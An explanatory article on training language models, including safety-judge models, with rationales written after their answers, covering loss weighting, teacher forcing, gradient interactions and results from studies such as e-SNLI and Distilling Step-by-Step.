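# Training models to write reasons after their answers, and whether it improves their judgement

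## Reasons before an answer and reasons after it

A large language model can write out its reasons before or after its answer. Chatbot users mostly know the first order, in which the model works through a problem in text and then answers. Researchers have also trained models to answer first and then justify the answer, hoping that training on the justifications would improve the answers.

A user asks a chatbot for a stronger bathroom cleaner, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. A second model, which checks the chatbot's replies for safety, might write "Bleach and vinegar react to give off chlorine gas. Unsafe." or "Unsafe. Bleach and vinegar react to give off chlorine gas." In both versions, "unsafe" is the answer and the sentence about chlorine is the rationale. The first version is reason-first and the second is answer-first. The literature also calls a rationale that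 follows the answer a post-hoc rationale.

A judge model scores, compares or classifies text, often text from another model. Prompts for judge models commonly ask for the reasons first. In one prompt from *TrustJudge* (2025), the judge must compare two responses, give a short explanation, and then output a verdict in square brackets.

### How a model writes, and how training changes it

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly speaking, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's illustration, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to other tokens. A chatbot produces all of its text by repeatedly picking one token, adding it to the end of the text, and running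 the model again on the longer text.

A judge's verdict also comes from next-token probabilities. After the bleach reply and a question about its safety, the network assigns some probability to "safe" and some to "unsafe", and comparing the two gives the verdict. Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentiment of a sentence the same way, by checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more likely next token.

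The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Prompting changes the text and the network's temporary internal state but not the weights, so whatever the model learned from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

Training works by penalty. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really comes next. If the judge gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that token is about 0.22 (in natural logarithms). If it gave 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. For a text of T predictions the training program averages these penalties:

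L = −(1/T) Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it)

It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this over many examples.

Developers first do this on an enormous body of general text. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In the usual supervised form of fine-tuning, the loss covers only the tokens of the response, and the instruction serves as context. For the safety judge, label-only training would use just "safe" or "unsafe" as the response. Training with rationales adds the sentence about chlorine gas, and each token of that sentence adds its own penalty to the loss.

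During training, the network always gets the preceding text from the training example, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose a half-trained judge leans towards calling the bleach reply safe. The training program records a large loss on "unsafe", puts "unsafe" into the context anyway, and moves on to the sentence about chlorine. So if the labels are right, the judge trains only on justifications of correct verdicts. Once it is in use, the judge writes its own verdict, and if it opens with "safe", it will probably go on to write a reason for "safe".

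Human-written reasons are expensive, so in much of the recent work a stronger model (the teacher) writes them and a smaller one (the student) trains on the result, a process called distillation. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a general move from human rationales to generated ones to reduce cost. Often the writer, human or machine, already has the label and has to explain it. The resulting text is called a label-conditioned rationale, and the writer would justify a wrong label just as readily.

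### Why a later reason cannot change an earlier answer

The network computes each token from earlier text only. In the transformer, the standard design for large language models, a mechanism called attention builds up a representation of each position by mixing in information from other positions. The 2025 draft of the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin gives a simplified formula:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

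Here xⱼ is the list of numbers standing for the token at position j, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i puts on it. The sum stops at i. When the judge produces "unsafe" as its opening word, the calculation contains no term for "chlorine", because that word does not exist yet. (Models such as BERT, which read in both directions, work differently, but they do not generate text.)

Probabilities show the same thing. For a given input, the two orders break up as follows:

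answer-first: p(answer, reason) = p(answer) × p(reason | answer)

reason-first: p(reason, answer) = p(reason) × p(answer | reason)

The probability of an answer depends on the written reason only if the reason comes first. If the reason comes after the answer, replacing it with nonsense would leave p(answer) unchanged. Suppose the judge writes its reason first, and writes the chlorine sentence 70% of the time and otherwise that vinegar is a food. If it then answers "unsafe" with probability 0.95 after the chlorine sentence and 0.2 after the food sentence, it answers "unsafe" in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5% of cases. Raising the share of chlorine sentences to 90% raises that figure to 87.5%, even though the probability of "unsafe" after each reason stays the same.

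All of this concerns the first verdict a judge writes, which it may reverse later in the output. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) had small open-weight judges choose the better of two responses, and compared the opening letter with the verdict finally stated. Qwen3-4B opened with one letter and then reasoned its way to the other on 15 of 271 pairs (5.5%). Phi-3.5-mini did so on 14 of 257 pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B on none of 300. When the two verdicts differ, the recorded answer depends on how the output is read. The software behind *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, generally takes the last matching verdict, so a late reversal would stand. In those cases, the judge has in effect reasoned before answering.

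Hidden reasoning causes a similar confusion. Developers now routinely train models to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. If a judge does this out of the user's sight and then displays "Unsafe" followed by an explanation, its answer depended on earlier reasoning even though the visible text puts the answer first. Villuri and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off the thinking mode of their Qwen3 judges.

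With those cases set aside, if a judge gives better verdicts when it justifies them afterwards, the written justification cannot be the cause. The improvement may come from training, because the same network produces the verdict and the reason, and training it on reasons may change how it processes the reply it is judging before it writes anything. It may also come from the prompt. The judge reads "Give a verdict, then defend it" before giving its verdict, and that instruction may well shift the probabilities compared with "give a verdict". Very small changes to a prompt can do this. When Villuri and colleagues relabelled the two responses from X and Y to 1 and 2, the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B would open with a verdict in both presentation orders rose from 50.6% to 67.6%. An experiment that changes the training and the prompt together cannot show which one caused the improvement.

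### From highlighted phrases to written explanations

The idea predates large language models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a simple linear classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One of them went through 1,800 labelled reviews and highlighted the phrases that would tell a reader to see the film or to avoid it, between eight and nine per review on average. For each phrase, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted and required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlighting only half of the training reviews already gave 91.7%. The test reviews had no highlights, so the gain came entirely from the highlights' effect on the classifier's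 weights. As future work, they proposed an objective that multiplies the probability of the label given the text by the probability of the rationale given the text and the label, which is the answer-first factorisation above. They argued that many settings of the weights will fit the labels, and that having to predict the rationales as well should push training towards settings that rely on the right evidence. This argument still motivates much of the field. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) followed this up with a model of how an annotator picks the phrases.

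Later attempts with marked words were mostly disappointing. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, judged that the various methods had generally failed to raise accuracy significantly, and their own improvements ranged from 0.4% to 3% across three datasets. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, tested two earlier methods on film-review sentences and got 84.9% and 84.8%, against 84.7% for a network with no rationales, though a word list, not a person, had marked the words. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to collect reasons written in ordinary sentences, as in e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with written explanations. A free-text reason can state a connection that no highlighted phrase contains, as with chlorine, which the chatbot's reply never mentions. Language models then became good enough to write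 such reasons themselves, and Just and colleagues brought these reasons into preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of responses where one is marked as better. They cite as one inspiration *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994). In that study, 14 pupils prompted to explain a biology text to themselves improved by 32% between tests, against 22% for 10 who read it twice, although the explainers also spent nearly twice as long on it.

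### Three questions that need separate experiments

Asking whether "reasons help" can mean three different things. The first is whether training on reasons makes a model's later answers more accurate. The second is whether writing a reason before an answer makes that answer more accurate. The third is whether the reasons describe how the model reached the answer.

To test the effect of training, an experimenter trains two copies of the safety judge, one on labels alone and the other on the same labels with rationales. The experimenter then gives both copies the same prompt and the same new replies, and counts each copy's correct verdicts. During the test, the copy trained on rationales can stop after "unsafe" without writing a rationale. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because a one-word verdict takes very little compute.

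Researchers can test the effect of writing the reason first by running the same judge, with fixed weights, once with room to reason and once without. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a 2025 study of how far judges agree with themselves, did roughly this. When its prompt demanded a verdict with no explanation, consistency generally fell on the easier comparisons. On the harder ones, it fell for weaker models such as Qwen3-30B, while a few strong models, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved a little. This is evidence about consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge can be consistently wrong. Part of the drop may also come from forcing a verdict out of a judge that would have started with something else. Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 pairs on which their Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict in both orders. When the two responses swapped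 places, the forced choice reversed on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write first. Neither result is evidence about the effect of training on reasons.

An accurate rationale may still not describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose the judge has learned to answer "unsafe" whenever the word "bleach" appears. Its verdict on the cleaning advice is right and its sentence about chlorine gas is true, but the sentence is a rationalisation, a plausible defence of an answer that the model reached on other grounds. A faithful rationale would report what produced the answer, which here is the presence of a word. Reading the rationale more carefully will not show which kind a judge writes. An experimenter has to change the input and check the verdict, for example by submitting a reply that warns people never to mix bleach with anything. Zaidan and colleagues found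 a human version of this difficulty when they compared annotators. Four of the passages that one person had marked as grounds for a positive label overlapped with passages that another had marked in support of a negative one, including "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

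## The training loss and the weight on the rationale

For a language model, taking the negative logarithm of the product of probabilities that Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko proposed gives a sum of two losses, one on the answer and one on the rationale. Many later methods also multiply the second loss by a coefficient, the rationale weight λ:

L = L_answer + λ · L_rationale

The rationale loss is an auxiliary loss, an extra objective that developers add to improve the model's performance on the main task. They may never use the rationales the model learns to write.

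### The two terms and one training step

Call the prompt x, the tokens of the correct answer y₁ to yₘ, and the tokens of the rationale r₁ to rₙ. The two terms are then:

L_answer = −(1/m) Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁), summed over the m answer tokens

L_rationale = −(1/n) Σ log p(rₖ | x, y, r₁ … rₖ₋₁), summed over the n rationale tokens

For the safety judge, y is "unsafe" (so m = 1, if the word is a single token) and r is the sentence about chlorine gas. Every prediction in the second formula has the correct answer in its context, because of teacher forcing. One training step goes like this:

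1. Take a batch of examples, and join each prompt, correct answer and rationale into one text.
2. Run the network over each text. One pass gives a prediction at every position.
3. Average the cross-entropy loss over the answer tokens to get L_answer.
4. Average it over the rationale tokens to get L_rationale. The prompt tokens add no loss.
5. Add the two, with the second multiplied by λ.
6. Compute the gradient of L, which tells how fast L changes with each of the network's weights, and move those weights a small step in the direction that lowers L.

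At λ = 0 the rationale adds no loss, and the step is the same as in label-only training.

### Ordinary fine-tuning already sets a large weight

Suppose a half-trained judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 0.69. A rationale of 100 tokens follows, with an average loss of 1.5 per token. The answer's share of the total depends heavily on how the training program adds these up:

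| How the losses combine | Answer part | Rationale part | Answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | 0.69 | 150 | 0.5% |
| Separate averages, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Separate averages, λ = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 82% |
| Separate averages, λ = 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.015 | 98% |

Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over all the response tokens. That average equals (m · L_answer + n · L_rationale) / (m + n), which gives the two losses the same relative weights as λ = n/m. A developer who fine-tunes on one-token verdicts with 100-token rationales is therefore using λ = 100, probably without knowing it. λ also varies from example to example, because a longer rationale gets a larger weight.

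*VCORE* (2025) describes uniform token weighting as the natural default because it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on the whole text. That is the right default for someone who wants a good model of the whole text, but someone who only wants the verdict has no particular reason to let the length of the rationale determine how much the verdict counts in the loss.

The shares also change during training. Suppose the judge learns to give "unsafe" a probability of 0.95, which lowers its answer loss to 0.05, while the rationale loss falls only to 1.2. At λ = 0.1, the answer's share then drops from 82% to 30%.

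### Share of the loss is not share of the gradient

Training changes the network through the gradient, and a token with a large loss does not necessarily have a large gradient. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the formula for a single token's gradient. The network assigns every item in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to an item's logit is that item's probability, minus 1 if the item is the correct token. The gradient on the correct token's logit therefore has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that token.

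The push on "unsafe" at a probability of 0.5 is 0.5. A rationale token with a loss of 1.5 has a probability of 0.22, so its push is 0.78. Its loss is 2.2 times the answer's, but its push is only about 1.6 times the answer's. The gap is wider for less likely tokens. At a probability of 0.001, a token's loss is 6.9, ten times the answer's, while its push is just under 1, about twice the answer's.

Pushes from different examples can also cancel. If half of the rationales for such replies open with "Bleach" and half with "Mixing", the best possible prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token then stays at 0.69 however long training continues, and the pushes average out to zero over many examples. The verdict on the reply is the same every time, so its pushes add up. More generally, the sum of 100 gradients of equal size is about 10 times as long as one of them if their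 directions are unrelated, and 100 times as long if they are aligned. For these reasons, the figure of 0.5% probably understates the answer's influence under ordinary fine-tuning. An experimenter would have to measure the gradients of the two losses separately to find the actual balance. Some methods for training one network on several tasks set the task weights from such measurements.

L_rationale is an average over tokens, so two sets of rationales with the same value may also teach quite different amounts. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) studies fine-tuning on long reasoning texts from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The main training signal came from a long tail of high-loss tokens, the most frequent of which were words that turn the argument in a new direction. Routine tokens, as in "3 + 2 = 5", had low losses and pulled the average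 down.

Huang and colleagues had a related problem with highlighted words. Their loss has the same form, but its second term depends on how strongly each word affects the classifier's output. They point out that these strengths can differ by orders of magnitude, which makes λ hard to set, so they rewrote one of their losses in terms of ratios.

### e-SNLI: a label and an explanation from one encoder

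*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) was the first large test of this loss with free-text reasons. It started from SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers saw the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction, and the explanation is that holding a stick takes a hand.

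Camburu and colleagues had a good reason to expect explanations to help. Models can often guess SNLI labels from the second sentence alone, because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly appear in contradictions. A network trained to predict labels from only the second sentences got 66 of the first 100 test items right. A similar network that had to write the explanations got about 7 right. A shortcut that fits the labels therefore does very little to reduce the loss on explanations.

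Their main model predated large pretrained transformers. It used a recurrent network, the sentence encoder, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. A small classifier chose a label from the two lists. A second recurrent network generated the explanation from the same lists and the label, which was supplied as a word. That label was the correct one during training and the classifier's prediction during testing. The explanation was never an input to the classifier, so the explanation loss could affect the label only by changing the shared encoder.

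Camburu and colleagues weighted the label loss by α and the explanation loss by 1 − α, so λ = (1 − α)/α. They tried nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, with four sizes of explanation network, and kept the combination with the best label accuracy on validation data. The chosen model had α = 0.6 (λ = 0.67) and a validation accuracy of 84.37%, compared with 84.30% for the same model without explanations, a difference of about seven sentence pairs out of nearly 10,000. The explanations also made almost no difference to test accuracy, which averaged 83.96% over five training runs with them and 84.01% without.

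This sweep includes no weight small enough for the answer to clearly dominate the loss, because Camburu and colleagues summed the explanation loss over words instead of averaging it. For a 15-word explanation, λ = 0.67 on the sum is equivalent to about λ = 10 on the average, and even their smallest weight, 0.11, is equivalent to about 1.7. The result shows that large weights did not harm this model, but it leaves open whether small ones would have helped.

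Training on explanations had some effect on the encoder. Camburu and colleagues reused its sentence representations for ten other tasks, and the explanation-trained version did significantly better than the label-only version on four and worse on one. Generating extra text was not enough by itself, since a control encoder trained with an extra network that had to reproduce the input sentences did significantly worse than the label-only version on six tasks and better on two. When the models were tested on two other entailment datasets without further training, however, the gains from explanations were under 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs.

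Choosing α by label accuracy lowered the quality of the explanations. The model predicted the correct label for 80 of the first 100 test items, and its explanations for those 80 scored only 35% for correctness. Camburu and colleagues also trained models that wrote the explanation first, then predicted the label from the explanation alone. The better of these wrote correct explanations 64% of the time, but its label accuracy was lower, at 81.7%.

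### Distilling Step-by-Step: two tasks with two prefixes

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, replaced the crowdworkers with a large language model. They gave a few worked examples to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and had it write a rationale and a label for each training input. They then trained much smaller T5 models, the smallest with 220 million parameters, on two separate tasks using the same inputs: producing the label when the input starts with "[label]", and the rationale when it starts with "[rationale]". The total loss is L_label + λ · L_rationale.

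This design generates the rationale from the input without conditioning on the answer, so its loss uses p(r | x) instead of the p(r | x, y) in the answer-first loss above. The two outputs are linked only through the network's shared weights. As with an answer-first model, the user can ask for the label alone.

Hsieh and colleagues compared this with label-only training and with a single sequence in which the rationale comes before the label. All the models in the table have 220 million parameters and saw the full training sets, and the figures are accuracies averaged over four runs:

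| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| One sequence, rationale first | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Two tasks, rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model | 89.12 | 48.15 | 63.25 | 63.00 |
| Two tasks, rationales from PaLM | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

ANLI is a harder entailment test, CQA asks common-sense questions, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems. The six-point gain on ANLI is substantial. The other gains are between one and three points, and the 2.9-point gain on SVAMP amounts to about six of its 200 test problems. On e-SNLI, the two-task model beat label-only training with an eighth of the examples.

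The paper's list of training settings includes the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, but not λ. Its ablations vary the teacher and the task design, but not λ. The code's documentation, as listed on Ecosyste.ms, recommends a coefficient of 0.5 on each loss, which is equivalent to λ = 1. The code builds on a library that by default averages the loss over tokens, so the rationale gets the same weight whether it is long or short.

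The single-sequence version has no coefficient, so the many rationale tokens outweigh the few label tokens in the loss. It therefore differs from the two-task version in its effective λ, as well as in the order of the text and what the label can depend on. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that multi-task training is much more effective than joint prediction. This is true of the two recipes as they ran them, but some of the advantage may come from the weight on the rationale.

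### What later designs changed

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, objected that the prefixes cut the connection between an answer and its rationale, so the two may not match. They put both in one sequence, with the answer first. Their objective has one term for the answer given the question and another for the rationale given the question and the answer. It has no coefficient, so the length of the rationale, which they capped at 300 tokens, again sets the weight. With GPT2-Large and T5-Large on four reasoning tasks, the single sequence beat the prefix design in six of eight comparisons. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, T5-Large scored 65.5% with the single sequence and 64.3% with the prefixes. The margins are small, and the effective weight again changed along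 with the design.

A third approach again uses a separate classifier, now attached to a pretrained language model. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, place a small classifier (a "head") on the network's internal state at the last token of the input. The rationale comes after that token, so the label cannot depend on the rationale. Training adds the ordinary next-token loss over the whole text, including a rationale that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after seeing the correct label. In use, the classifier labels the input and the model writes nothing.

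*LARF* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure for a judge at Tencent that grades web pages for relevance to a search query on a six-point scale. An 8-billion-parameter model with only a classifier reached 48.95% accuracy on about 16,000 test items, and it reached 50.65% with the rationale loss added during training. The difference of around 270 items is more than chance in the choice of test items would easily produce, though a second training run might have given a somewhat different gap.

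Some work on larger models trains only on the rationale, with the correct answer as fixed context and no loss on it. In preference learning, the same kind of coefficient multiplies a rationale loss, which is added to a loss on pairs of responses.

### Few experiments vary the weight

Published sweeps over λ are rare. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* contains the closest modern counterpart to the e-SNLI sweep, since it reads the label before the rationale and averages each loss separately. Its formula has a coefficient α on the rationale loss and β on the label loss, so λ = α/β. Xu and colleagues tried three values on four models. The scores are averages over seven language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark:

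| Model | Label-only | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.29 | 87.28 | 87.52 | 86.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.09 | 86.84 | 87.23 | 86.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.34 | 79.95 | 81.57 | 77.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.50 | 85.05 | 83.61 | 82.67 |

All four models improved at λ = 0.5, three did best at λ = 1, and all four did worse at λ = 2 than at λ = 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that a large weight can hurt 4-billion-parameter models, while 8-billion-parameter models tolerate λ = 1. Size cannot fully explain this, because the smallest model gained most at λ = 1.

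These are single training runs, and a few small tasks move the averages. Qwen3-4B's drop at λ = 1 comes entirely from CB, an entailment task with 250 training and 250 test examples. On the other six tasks taken together, it improved by about 0.7 points at λ = 1 but got worse at λ = 2. More than half of Llama-3.2-3B's gain at λ = 1 comes from COPA, which has 500 test questions about causes and effects. The next-token loss also covers the input text, so λ doesn't weight only the rationales. When Xu and colleagues kept that loss at λ = 1 but removed the rationales, Llama-3.2-3B scored 78.44 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.99. So the rationales account for most of the improvement on these two models, although the best value of λ remains very uncertain.

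The other recent sweeps concern reason-first training. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) trained smaller models to sort financial headlines into 35 classes, using reasoning and labels from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Without explicit weights, the many reasoning tokens outweighed the label in the loss, and the student did not reliably learn to classify. They therefore averaged the loss over the reasoning and the label separately and tried five weightings, ranging from λ = 99 down to 0.01 in the notation used here (their own λ is the label's share). They settled on equal shares, λ = 1 in this notation, as the most stable. In the later *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) again chose equal shares after trying alternatives. In both studies the label comes after the reasoning and can use it, so the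 best balance for an answer-first judge may well differ.

Other work changes the weight during training. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, starts with a high weight on the reasoning tokens and lowers it towards the weight on the answer. The aim is to establish well-formed reasoning early and then concentrate on correct answers. Xu and colleagues mention such a schedule as future work for their design.

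Much of the remaining work weights individual tokens. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called TALR that gives each token a weight proportional to exp(−loss/τ), where τ is the median loss in the batch. If τ is 1.5, a token with a loss of 0.5 gets about five times the weight of one with a loss of 3. Other methods in the survey do the opposite and keep only the tokens with the highest losses. A high loss may mark a crucial step or a mistake by the teacher, and there is no way to tell which from the loss alone. *Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* tries to solve this by replacing a token and checking whether the final answer becomes wrong. That test can't be applied directly to a rationale written after the answer, because replacing a word in the rationale cannot change the answer.

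Sweeps of λ are rare partly because each value needs its own training run. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a safety classifier with separate loss terms for its reasoning, label, explanation and formatting. Its developers avoided tuning the settings extensively because of the extra computation and the risk of overfitting, though they acknowledged that tuning might have brought modest improvements.

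### Very small and very large weights

As λ goes to zero, training approaches label-only training. The model may still write something after its verdict, but it has learned little or nothing about what a good rationale looks like. The rationale's influence on training can shrink more slowly than λ, because common optimisers such as Adam divide each network weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A network weight that gets its gradient almost entirely from rationale tokens will therefore move about as far at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 1. Most network weights affect both the answer and the rationale, and for those a smaller λ does shift the updates towards the answer.

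As λ grows, the answer loss matters less, and in the limit the model trains only on rationales. The safety judge would then get better at explaining why a reply is unsafe once the word "unsafe" has been written, but it would get no direct training in when to write that word. Gradient clipping, a routine safeguard, can make this worse because it shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a set limit. If the rationale's gradient has length 10, the answer's has length 1, and the two are at right angles, clipping the total to length 1 reduces the answer's contribution to about a tenth of its original size.

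### Tuning the weight on answer accuracy

If only the verdicts matter, the developer should choose λ by the accuracy of the verdicts on validation examples. The total loss is unsuitable for this because it changes with λ even when the model does not. In the example with 100 rationale tokens, the same judge has a total loss of 0.84 at λ = 0.1 and 2.19 at λ = 1. The total loss is also a poor guide to when to stop training, since improvements in the rationales may keep lowering it while the verdicts get worse.

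A sensible way to choose the weight on the rationale is to average the two losses separately and try values spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, with 0 as the label-only baseline. Every run should use the same examples and test prompt, and be scored only on the first verdict. The baseline should have as many runs as the other settings combined, for example with different learning rates. Otherwise, the best of five rationale-trained models is compared with a single baseline run. The e-SNLI comparison on the validation set was even more uneven, with 36 combinations of settings on one side, and there was then no gain on the test set.

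Small validation sets make the choice of λ unreliable. At 85% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error is about 1.1 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring weights in the table from Xu and colleagues. Comparing two models on the same examples reduces this noise somewhat, and repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much of a gap comes from randomness in training. If several values of λ still do about equally well, a developer who also wants readable rationales can take the largest.

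## How a loss on later words can change an earlier answer

The loss on a reason written after a verdict can change later verdicts, although the reason cannot change the verdict it follows. If the safety judge gives "chlorine" too low a probability while training on the bleach reply, the loss will slightly change the weights it uses to judge the next reply.

This mechanism explains how training on a rationale can affect an answer, but not why the answer should improve. The rationale might direct training towards relevant features of the input. The network might learn to prepare the rationale while it is still working out the answer. Or the extra words might slow overfitting, regardless of their content.

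### Two routes from the reason to the verdict

The network predicts "unsafe" from its internal state at the last token of the prompt (the answer position). When it later predicts "chlorine", it uses attention to draw on the states at "bleach", "vinegar", the answer position and every other earlier token. During training, the gradient flows back through these connections, so a poor prediction of "chlorine" changes the weights that computed the earlier states, including the one used to predict "unsafe".

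The other route is through the weights, which are the same at every position in a transformer. A weight change that improves the prediction of "chlorine" therefore also changes the calculation at the answer position, even without attention.

Under teacher forcing, the word "unsafe" is fixed text from the training example, so neither route involves the judge choosing that word. The loss on the reason therefore cannot directly push the judge towards whichever verdict is easier to defend.

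Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient exactly into three parts, relative to the state at a chosen position and layer:

total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part for the state at the answer position comes from the loss on "unsafe". The pre-cached part comes from the loss on later words, which reaches the state through attention. The shared part covers all paths that do not pass through this state, such as those through the state at "bleach". In label-only training, the pre-cached part is zero and only the answer loss contributes to the shared part.

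To see how much each part matters, Rofin and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network learned something even about squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The direct part's estimated influence on this learning was indistinguishable from zero (between −4.7 and 2.7, in arbitrary units). The pre-cached part contributed between 0.6 and 3.1, and the shared part between 2.9 and 9.9. Predicting Othello moves is very different from judging safety, so the result may not carry over to language models that do the latter. If it does, a judge may learn more from a rationale through the shared weights than through attention to the answer position.

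### When the two losses agree

A small training step on L_answer + λ · L_rationale changes the answer loss by approximately:

ΔL_answer ≈ −η · |g|² · (1 + λ · ρ · c)

Here η is the step size and g is the gradient of the answer loss. The rationale gradient is ρ times as long as g, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). *CHERRY* (2026) measures the coupling between losses with the same kind of product, and credits an earlier method, gradient surgery, with formally treating conflicts between gradients.

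Suppose the rationale gradient is ten times as long as the answer gradient and points slightly against it, with c = −0.2. At λ = 1, the bracket equals −1, so the answer loss rises as fast as it would have fallen in label-only training. At λ = 0.1, the bracket is 0.8, so the answer loss still falls, but a little more slowly. *DICE* (2025), a study of correcting models' reasoning, warns of such a mismatch in a mathematics dataset whose training texts average 135 rationale tokens for each answer token.

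Agreement between the two losses can also change during training. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20 the gradients are −60 and −40, so the auxiliary loss speeds up progress on the main task. At θ = 5 they are −10 and 10. If the auxiliary loss is weighted by λ = 1, they cancel, and training stops there with a main loss of 25. For other values of λ, training stops at θ = 10/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.1 would leave a main loss of only 0.83, though the auxiliary loss would also help less early on.

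Du and colleagues then trained an image classifier to recognise one class of object, with a second class as the auxiliary task. For similar pairs, such as Siberian huskies and malamutes, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients was higher. The auxiliary task sped up early learning, but final accuracy was about the same as without it. For unrelated pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, the cosine was mostly negative and accuracy stayed below that of single-task training. Ignoring the auxiliary gradient whenever the cosine was negative eventually recovered the lost accuracy, but took effect only after about 15,000 steps. The early gains for similar pairs suggest that researchers who stop a rationale experiment early could mistake faster learning for a better final judge.

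*Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) adds that a cosine of 1 is not ideal either, since the auxiliary task then teaches the same features as the main one. Useful auxiliary labels should give a cosine between 0 and 1. For a judge, it is more relevant to compare the rationale gradient on training replies with the answer gradient on held-out replies. Labels alone can usually drive the training loss close to zero, so a rationale has to help on replies the judge has not seen.

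### Reasons that point to relevant features

The feature account extends Zaidan and colleagues' argument for highlighted phrases to written reasons. Suppose a judge model calls every reply that mentions bleach "unsafe". The word "bleach" isn't enough to predict whether the reason will concern toxic gas, burns or a ruined carpet. Training on the reasons should make the network represent these hazards, and it can then use those representations to reach its verdict.

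Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, work out how much data this could save. In their theory, as in answer-first training, the learner sees reasoning during training but only errors in the answer count afterwards. Learning from answers alone takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε, where ε is the acceptable error rate and d measures the complexity of the set of candidate rules. With reasoning, the number is proportional to d/I(ε). To find I(ε), take each candidate rule h whose answers are wrong on more than ε of inputs, and compare it with the correct rule h*:

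I(h*, h) = −log P(h and h* give the same answer and the same reasoning)

I(ε) is the smallest of these values. The definition does not depend on whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer.

Suppose the bleach shortcut gives the wrong verdict on 2% of replies. If training uses only labels, the shortcut has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of making no visible error on ten training examples. If training also uses reasons, and the shortcut's verdict and reason both match the correct ones on only 70% of replies, that chance drops to 2.8% (0.7¹⁰). Each example then provides about 18 times as much information against the shortcut (0.36 nats instead of 0.02).

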